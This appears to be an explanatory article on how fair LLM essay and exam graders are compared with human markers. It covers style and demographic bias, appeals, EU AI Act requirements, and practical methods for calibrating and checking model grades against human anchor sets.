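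Llama seems to have deducted a nearly fixed number of points from informal essays, despite the instruction. The models gave whole-number scores, and the published effect size implies that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points.

Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate informal language with low quality because it appears mostly in low-quality training text. Style may matter less in mathematics because answers are easier to check. But these mathematics questions were easy enough that both models gave most answers nearly full marks. Style might have more influence on harder problems, where it is more difficult for a model to determine whether an answer is right.

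The experiment is good evidence that these two models ignored an instruction about style. It is weaker evidence that they are less fair than people, because the researchers gave each question a single human score and had no one grade the reworded versions. Human graders might have deducted as much or more. Many essay rubrics also reward formal style, and under those rubrics part of the penalty would be correct.

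The results fit what Mathew and colleagues found in real essays, where models tended to underrate well-developed work with minor language errors. So a generous grader who overlooks such errors would disagree with the model most about the students who make them.

### Race, language and income

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) looked for differences between demographic groups. It used ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students, with information about each writer's background. GPT-4o scored roughly 5,200 of the essays on a scale of 1 to 6. These essays are not public, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The prompt included a rubric, a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive each score.

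The gaps between groups in GPT-4o's scores, measured in standard deviations, were:

| Groups compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Black and Asian or Pacific Islander students | 0.71 |
| Economically disadvantaged students and others | 0.38 |
| English language learners and others | 0.34 |
| Male and female students | 0.08 |

Both GPT-4o and the human raters, who had received anti-bias training, gave Black students lower scores on average than Asian or Pacific Islander students. Within each group, the difference between GPT-4o's average and the human average was small or negligible. Burleigh and colleagues conclude that the model showed little bias and that its bigger fault was bunching scores at 3 and 4.

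That reading of the averages is reasonable, but it depends partly on what counts as small. Burleigh and colleagues treat a gap below 0.5 standard deviations as having no practical importance, but in the cut-score example, a group whose marks are 0.34 standard deviations lower has a failure rate of 25 per cent instead of 16. A gap that size would matter a great deal if it came from the grader rather than the essays, and we can't tell which from group averages alone.

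Compression also makes group averages harder to interpret. A model that pulls all scores towards the middle will raise the average of a low-scoring group, which looks generous. But a strong writer in that group may still get a 4 for an essay that a person would have given a 5. Burleigh and colleagues raise this possibility. GPT-4o gave no essay a 6, although the percentages in the prompt suggest that about 30 of the 5,200 deserved one. Telling the model that only 0.61 per cent of essays get a 6 may have discouraged it from giving any.

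A better test would compare students from different groups whose essays received the same human score, as Burleigh and colleagues suggest. Any bias in the human scores would still affect the result.

In those tests, the model could infer a student's background only from the writing. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) instead told four models about the student. The models wrote feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, and the researchers changed only one sentence of the prompt. When that sentence mentioned the student's race, an English language learner designation or a learning disability, the models often gave the same essay more praise and less substantive criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

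This study measured comments rather than marks, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model can praise heavily while marking strictly. The study still gives teachers a reason to leave such details out of a grading prompt. The kinder comments could also harm the students who receive them, because those students get less advice on how to improve.

### Is one consistent grader fairer?

The best argument for automation is that a student's grade would no longer depend on which instructor they happen to get. In the two-class example, work that the model marks at 52 fails with the strict instructor and passes with the generous one. That difference is hard to defend when both classes count towards the same degree or scholarship.

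A single automated grader applies its mistakes to everyone, and how serious this is depends on the mistake. If a model marks all work five marks too low, the department can add five marks or lower the pass mark. If it penalizes a particular way of writing, no single adjustment works, and students who write that way lose marks in every course that uses the model.

Suppose a student takes ten courses with ten instructors, whose severity varies with a standard deviation of 5 marks. Some are strict and some generous, so their differences partly cancel, and luck affects the student's overall average with a standard deviation of only

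$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.6 \text{ marks}.$$

A model that deducts three marks for informal writing lowers this student's average by the full three marks, however many courses there are. The student would probably do better with the ten instructors, unless they all dislike informal writing too, in which case averaging won't help and the model might even deduct less. Researchers could settle this by giving reworded essays to both instructors and models.

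The case for using one grader is stronger when a single exam is decisive, because the student has no other courses over which the luck of getting a harsh or lenient grader could average out.

Automation also makes students' marks depend on which model the department chose, instead of which instructor they happened to get. In the programming course that Aytutuldu and colleagues studied, two models marked the same 73 final exams on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o averaged 36.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 43.6, although their total marks correlated at 0.91. If the pass mark had been just above 34, Gemini would have failed about a quarter of the students and GPT-4o probably more than 40 per cent. The choice of model doesn't affect comparisons between classmates, who are all marked by the same one, but it does affect comparisons with students at another university, or with next year's students if the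 department changes models.

A department can also test a model for consistency and much else. It can give the model the same essay in several styles before using it, as Jadhav and colleagues recommend, and repeat the test after each update. That test would be difficult to run on dozens of instructors, who would notice the repeated essays. A model's faults are therefore easier to find than an instructor's, but they affect more students if nobody looks for them.

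### Errors that nobody appeals

Students have good reason to appeal a mark that is too low but little reason to report one that is too high, so appeals probably correct only the mistakes that lower a student's mark.

In the programming course, models marked about 850 quizzes and exams. Students filed 185 appeals, 137 of which (74 per cent) changed the mark. The appealed papers had low marks, averaging 21.6 out of 100 before the appeals and 34.4 after. Some students complained, for example, that they got no credit for partly correct answers. The increases raised the average across all the papers by almost 3 marks.

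These figures fit the idea that students report only harsh errors, but they don't test it. Aytutuldu and colleagues did not regrade papers that nobody appealed, so the number of marks that were too high is unknown. An instructor could easily estimate this number by regrading a random sample of those papers without seeing the original marks.

The 74 per cent may overstate how often the original marks were wrong. Models helped to review the appeals, and the prompt included the student's objection. If the objection made a model too likely to raise a mark, some marks that were already correct would have gone up.

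If appeals only raise marks, they make the final marks lenient even when the grader is unbiased. Suppose a model marks 50 papers ten marks too low and another 50 ten marks too high. If half of the first group appeal successfully and nobody in the second group appeals, the final marks are 2.5 marks too high on average. A department that judges its grader by the number of complaints will also tend to prefer a generous model, even if a stricter one is more accurate. If the department later uses the final marks as reference grades, the leniency becomes part of the standard.

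The benefit may also be uneven among students with harsh marks, because some are more confident about challenging a grade than others. Aytutuldu and colleagues don't compare the students who appealed with those who didn't.

The course's students did not trust the system, even though they could appeal their marks. Of the 49 who answered an end-of-term survey, 43 opposed using it again and none expressed confidence in its fairness. Final exam averages were around 40, so students' dislike of their marks may have influenced their opinion of the grader.

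### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education as high-risk, but the main rules for them won't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules to that date, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives. A system already in use by that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

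The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that proposes grades for quizzes, assignments or exams as high-risk if those grades contribute to a final result. A system that only gives feedback to help students learn is not high-risk, unless teachers also use its output to decide grades. Human involvement, such as a teacher approving every mark, does not change the classification, but the rules for high-risk systems require it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

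These details could still change. The European Commission's consultation on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* was open until 23 July 2026. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, used the consultation to object to a broad definition.

Companies that provide high-risk systems must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The 2026 amendment also allows organisations that use such systems, which would include universities, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A university could not repeat the ASAP 2.0 analysis on its own students without such data.

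The duty to correct bias fits a model that penalises non-native phrasing better than one that is severe on everyone. A model that took five marks off every student would treat all groups alike, even though it could double the failure rate. Technical standards might eventually clarify how a provider should test for either problem. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development.

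The draft guidelines also exempt some software that checks human graders. For example, a tool might flag an instructor who has always given high grades for an assignment and suddenly gives low ones for similar work. A person would then investigate. Such a tool could catch a change in an instructor's standard, but not a standard that had been too generous from the start.

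## How can a course calibrate an LLM grader?

Calibrating an LLM grader means comparing its marks with trusted human marks on a sample of work, called an anchor set, and using the differences to correct the rest. The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whose standard the model should match.
2. Have people mark the anchor set without seeing the model's marks.
3. Measure the model's bias, both overall and at different levels of work.
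4. Correct the rubric, the prompt or the marks.
5. Test the corrected grader on work that played no part in the correction.
6. Check again whenever the model, the prompt or the assignment changes.

With enough anchors, this correction can bring a model's average to within a mark or two of the chosen standard. It does much less to fix misjudgements of individual students, because it is based only on the mark and so adjusts every essay with the same mark equally.

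### Whose marks go into the anchor set?

A model calibrated to a generous instructor will be generous too, so a moderated panel is usually a better standard than one person. Two or three people, at least one of whom doesn't teach the students, mark the same scripts independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on most. Averaging their marks reduces random error, and the discussion can show whether the more generous marker missed a mistake or chose to forgive it. If the department agrees to forgive such mistakes, it can write that into the rubric for the model to follow.

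The panel should finish marking before anyone looks at the model's marks, because seeing them could influence the panel's own. It should also keep each person's marks from before the discussion, because an average hides how generous each person was. If the markers can't all mark every script, they can all mark the same few, which allows the same adjustment for severity that researchers make before training a model.

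### How many essays does it take?

Suppose the gaps between the model's marks and the panel's have a standard deviation of 8 marks. This is a realistic figure, since Corsi and colleagues' results imply values from about 6 to 10 at their three universities. With $n$ randomly chosen essays, the 95 per cent margin on the estimated bias is

$$1.96 \times \frac{8}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or 2.9 marks with 30 essays and 1.6 with 100. If 30 essays suggest that the model marks 2 too low, the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from 5 too low to 1 too high. Halving the margin takes four times as many essays, so a margin of one mark would take about 250.

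In exploratory tests that were not part of the study's original plan, Sunkavalli tried anchors on the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli estimated each model's bias from a set of anchors, subtracted it from the model's scores, and measured the remaining error on 400 other essays, repeating this with 200 random splits of the data.

| Anchor essays | Average root mean squared error |
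|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Thirty anchors gave more than 90% of the improvement that 100 gave. This is because, with $n$ anchors, uncertainty in the estimated bias adds only $s^2/n$ to the mean squared gap, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If $s$ is 160 points, the predicted errors for the three sizes of anchor set are 168, 163 and 161, very close to what Sunkavalli found.

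Using 100 anchor essays instead of ten hardly changes the average error, but it could change how many students pass. An error in the estimated bias moves every student's score in the same direction, and the standard error of that estimate is about 50 points with ten essays and 16 with 100.

Calibration may not be worthwhile for a small course. In a class of 60, having two people mark 30 anchors takes as much work as having one person mark the whole class. Calibration makes more sense for a course with several hundred students, or for an assignment that a department uses every year.

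### Does the bias change with the level of the work?

Measuring bias at each grade level takes more essays than measuring it overall. If 100 anchor essays are divided equally among five levels, each level has 20 essays and a margin of error of about 3.5 marks. A random sample would include even fewer very weak and very strong essays, so it helps to add some deliberately. The overall bias calculation must then give those essays less weight because they are overrepresented.

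A course can easily exaggerate compression at this step, since some essays will be in the lowest group only because their marker was harsh. Using two independent markers solves this problem. Sunkavalli grouped American school essays by the first rater's score and then compared the models' scores with the second rater's. All 11 models still compressed their scores on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no compression, and the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, showed the reverse pattern. A course therefore needs to check for compression on its own assignment before correcting for it.

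### Correct the rubric first

Before adjusting any marks, instructors should read the essays with the largest gaps, because the cause may be a badly worded rule. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming course whose rubric took off a point unless the student explicitly mentioned division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who had written some version of "you cannot divide by 0", and 45 per cent of the scores for the question were wrong. After the researchers changed the rule to accept any explanation of the idea, the error rate fell to 14 per cent. The second figure comes from different models, so the new wording may not explain the whole improvement.

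Rewording a rule like this can fix the marks of the students it affected. Adding a fixed number of marks would have raised everyone else's scores too.

### Should the marks be shifted or stretched?

If the model is still biased, the simplest correction is to add or subtract a constant. Corsi and colleagues estimated a constant for each model from the 153 assignments they had set aside for calibration, then applied it to the other 608. They also tried stretching the marks so that both the average and the spread matched the human ones. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

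| Correction | Mean absolute error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39 | 0.393 |
| Add 3.9 marks | 6.71 | 0.459 |
| Match the human average and spread | 7.58 | 0.491 |

Adding a constant improved both QWK and the average error. Stretching the marks as well raised QWK further but made the average error larger than with no correction. The same thing happened with the weighted average of the three models, where stretching raised QWK by another 0.043 but added 1.15 marks to the average error.

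The identity that splits the mean squared gap into three parts explains both results. Adding a constant removes the part due to the difference in averages and leaves the other two unchanged. Claude gained most because it was the most biased. GPT-5.4's average error fell by about 0.37 marks, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had little bias to remove, did not reliably improve.

Once the averages are equal, the mean squared gap is

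$$\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2-2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h,$$

where $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ are the spreads of the model's and the human's marks and $\rho$ is their correlation. For a given human spread and correlation, this is smallest when $\sigma_m=\rho\,\sigma_h$. If a model correlates at 0.5 with the human marks, its error is therefore smallest when its marks are only half as spread out as theirs. Some compression is the right response to uncertainty.

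Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of 10, the model's have one of 5, and the correlation is 0.5. The root mean squared error is 8.7 and QWK is 0.40. Stretching the model's marks to a standard deviation of 10 raises the error to 10.0 and QWK to 0.50. The error rises because stretching doubles every mark's distance from the average, including the part that came from misjudging the essay. QWK still rises because it measures the actual error relative to the error expected by chance, and the wider marks increase the chance error even more.

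Sunkavalli's results fit the same formula. Matching the whole distribution of human scores left an error of 178 points, compared with 160 for removing only the bias. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the models' correlations with them averaged about 0.515, so the formula gives an error of about 177 for distribution matching, even without overfitting. Sunkavalli nevertheless attributes the larger error to overfitting, which means following chance features of the anchor set too closely. The best straight-line correction would leave an error of about 154, which Sunkavalli's linear correction achieved. Reducing it further would require a model that ranks the essays better or a correction that uses more than the score.

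The choice between shifting and stretching depends on the purpose. A department that wants each mark to be as close as possible to the panel's should shift the marks to remove the bias and be wary of stretching them. If it needs the right number of students in each degree class, it could stretch the marks, but more marks would then be far from the panel's.

Shifting also has a drawback when a model compresses its marks. The combined models in Corsi and colleagues' study marked about 2.6 marks too low on average, but they marked work that had received less than 50 about 11.6 marks too high. Adding 2.6 to every mark would correct the average and bring the strongest work closer to its human marks, but the weakest work would then be marked about 14 marks too high.

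No correction can be tested fairly on the anchor set used to fit it. Subtracting the average gap makes the bias on those essays exactly zero, even if the estimate is poor for other students' essays. Choosing the best of many prompts on the anchor set also makes that prompt look better than it is, because some of its success will be luck.

### Passing and failing after calibration

Removing a model's bias can prevent most wrongful failures but still leave many wrong decisions. Sunkavalli tested this on Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper models, with a pass mark of 600.

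| Share of all essays | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the human reference, failed by the model | 56% | 10% |
| Failed by the human reference, passed by the model | 1% | 16% |
| Total in disagreement | 57% | 26% |

The correction used 100 anchors and raised every score by the same amount. With the higher scores, most of the essays that should have passed did, but so did some that should have failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass/fail decisions without human help, even after calibration.

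The Brazilian scores may themselves be unreliable, so Sunkavalli also ran an uncalibrated test on one set of American essays with two trained raters. Among essays scored from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark, the models failed between 11 and 86 per cent of all essays that the second rater had passed. The first rater did this with only 4 per cent. (These are shares of all the essays, as in the table.)

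Having people mark everything near the border is an obvious remedy, but it can be a lot of work. Suppose a model's marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and its typical error after calibration is 8 marks. If the pass mark is 50, about 38 per cent of the class will be within 8 marks of it.

### When the model changes

A correction can become wrong overnight if the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared older and newer models from the same companies on the same Brazilian essays:

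| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a department switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its average score would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Calibrating each version separately with 100 anchors reduced this false decline to almost zero on average, and to within about 13 points of zero in 95 per cent of trials.

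Detecting a change takes fewer essays than correcting one. The course keeps a fixed set of essays, has both versions of the model score them, and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. Twenty are enough for large changes because the test compares two scores of the same essay, so differences in quality between essays cancel out.

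This check needs no new human marks, and it shows the direction and size of the change. It doesn't show whether the new version's marks are closer to the panel's, so a course should recalibrate after a large change. Where the provider allows it, a course can also use one dated version of the model for the whole term.

A new assignment needs a new calibration even if the model stays the same. Between the Brazilian and American essays, some models' severity differed by up to 0.84 standard deviations of the human scores. Corsi and colleagues similarly conclude that evidence from one university doesn't justify using a model at another.

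### Using only the model's ranking

If a model is equally generous to every essay, its generosity doesn't change their order. A course could therefore have the model rank the essays and have people set the grade boundaries, so that the model's generosity doesn't affect the grades.

In *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, three student assistants and GPT-4 assessed 60 sets of five short answers on macroeconomics, first ranking the answers in each set and then giving them points. For rankings, the average QWK was 0.687 between two humans and 0.691 between GPT-4 and a human. GPT-4 was more lenient with points, averaging 1.81 on questions worth 3 to 5 points, while the humans averaged between 1.23 and 1.35. It also favoured longer answers more than the humans did when giving points, but not detectably when ranking.

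Ranking five short answers is much easier than ranking 200 essays, and this version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for whole exams. In that study, a model regraded exams in four subjects from American law schools. With a detailed rubric, its grades correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93. The model was GPT-5, according to the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the model in some cases matched a professor's grades almost as closely as the professor would when regrading the same exams later.

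A correlation of 0.93 is high, but it is the best result rather than a typical one, and it doesn't measure how generous the model is. Even at 0.93, some students would get a different grade from the model than from the professor. Suppose the top 20 students in a class of 100 get an A. If the marks are normally distributed and correlate at 0.93, the model and the professor would agree on about 16 of the 20 A's. At a correlation of 0.7, they would agree on about 11.

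Fixed quotas like these also create a fairness problem. If a fifth of every class gets an A, a student in a strong class needs better work than a student in a weak one. Instead of using quotas, people could read several scripts near each likely grade boundary and decide where it should fall. This keeps a human standard without requiring anyone to mark the whole class, although generous readers will set lower boundaries. Neither method corrects a model that ranks informal writing too low.

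### Sending uncertain cases to people

Korthals and colleagues tested a way to divide grading between models and people. They had three small OpenAI models score each answer 20 times, took the most frequent score as the mark, and measured certainty as the share of runs that gave that score. They also pooled the three models' scores. If certainty was below 70 per cent, a human score replaced the model's. They used 46 students' answers to 130 questions in five assignments. Three or four people had already graded each assignment, so the researchers simulated human review by picking one of those people's scores at random.

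The pooled models did well on the four assignments the researchers had kept for testing. Without human review, one student's grade was 3.2 points below the human graders' range on a 10-point scale. With review, no grade was more than 0.4 points outside that range, and 84 to 91 per cent were inside it. Human grading time fell by 26 to 58 per cent. The paper's abstract gives savings of 40 to 90 per cent, but the individual models that saved more time on these assignments also let more errors through.

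The method can't catch an error that a model repeats every time. Korthals and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave very consistent scores whether or not they matched the human ones. Reviewing only its uncertain scores saved 93 per cent of the grading time and raised the share of course grades within the human range from 78 to 87 per cent. Adding two weaker models exposed more disagreements and raised the share to 96 per cent, but the time saved fell to about 40 per cent.

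Repeated marking does not reveal a steady bias. If a model always gives 6 to work that the panel would give 8, all 20 runs will agree, so nobody will review the mark. In Corsi and colleagues' study, each model put between 87 and 99 per cent of assignments in the same degree class every time it marked them, even though its marks were often far from the human ones. The models' stated confidence did not help identify these errors either.

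Mixing human and model marks can also create unfairness between students in the same class. If a generous instructor reviews the uncertain answers while a stricter model marks the rest, some students will gain marks simply because the model was unsure about their answers. Korthals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among several graders at random may have averaged out differences in generosity. Their graders were also unusually consistent, with differences between them accounting for only 0.1 per cent of the variation in question scores. A course with a single instructor should calibrate the model to the standard the instructor uses for reviews and have someone check a random sample of the marks the model was confident about.

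A course can also reverse the roles, so that the professor grades every exam and the model looks for possible mistakes. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the law study's co-authors, recommended this order to the ABA Journal, partly because students expect a human to grade their exams. Jack Graves, a law professor at Syracuse University, told the magazine that he lets the model grade first and then spot-checks it. Graves's approach saves more time, while Schwarcz's produces independent human marks that could also serve as anchors. If the professor is more generous than the model, comparing raw marks will flag many exams for that reason alone. Subtracting the average difference first would leave the exams on which the two disagree for other reasons.

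### Starting a new session for each essay

Marking many essays in one conversation lets earlier essays influence later ones. In the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, both models gave much higher marks when they marked the essays in a single chat. The simplest precaution is to start a new session with the full instructions for each essay.

The macroeconomics study supports this. When GPT-4 scored five answers in one request, its scores averaged about 0.5 points higher than the human examiners'. When it scored each answer in a separate request, the gap fell to about 0.2 points, and its average correlation with the examiners rose from 0.81 to 0.84, about the same as the examiners' correlation with one another. Separate requests seem to have helped it focus on one answer, but neither study tested whether marks drift over a session. An instructor could check for drift by placing copies of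 the same few essays at the beginning, middle and end of a long session.

Scoring each criterion in a separate session can also help. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each of the five ENEM competencies in a separate request, which roughly halved the halo effect.

Marking each essay in a new session prevents one essay from affecting another's mark, but it doesn't remove a bias that the model brings to every essay. Marking each essay several times and averaging the results doesn't remove it either. Sunkavalli found that averaging made scores more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still not as accurate as a second trained rater's.

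### What should a validation report say about its human graders?

A report on an LLM grader usually names the model and describes the prompt, but often says little about the people whose marks it had to match. Leong and colleagues' anaesthesia study, for example, leaves out each examiner's average. A useful report would state:

- how many people marked each script, what training and experience they had, and whether they taught the students;
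- what instructions they followed, including unwritten rules such as giving students the benefit of the doubt;
- whether they saw the model's marks or one another's, and how they settled disagreements;
- each person's average and spread on scripts that all of them marked, before any moderation;
- how well they agreed with one another, on the same measures the report uses for the model;
- how the researchers chose the scripts, and what share of them received very high or very low marks;
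- the model's bias and average error against each person separately, with margins of error, as well as against the panel.
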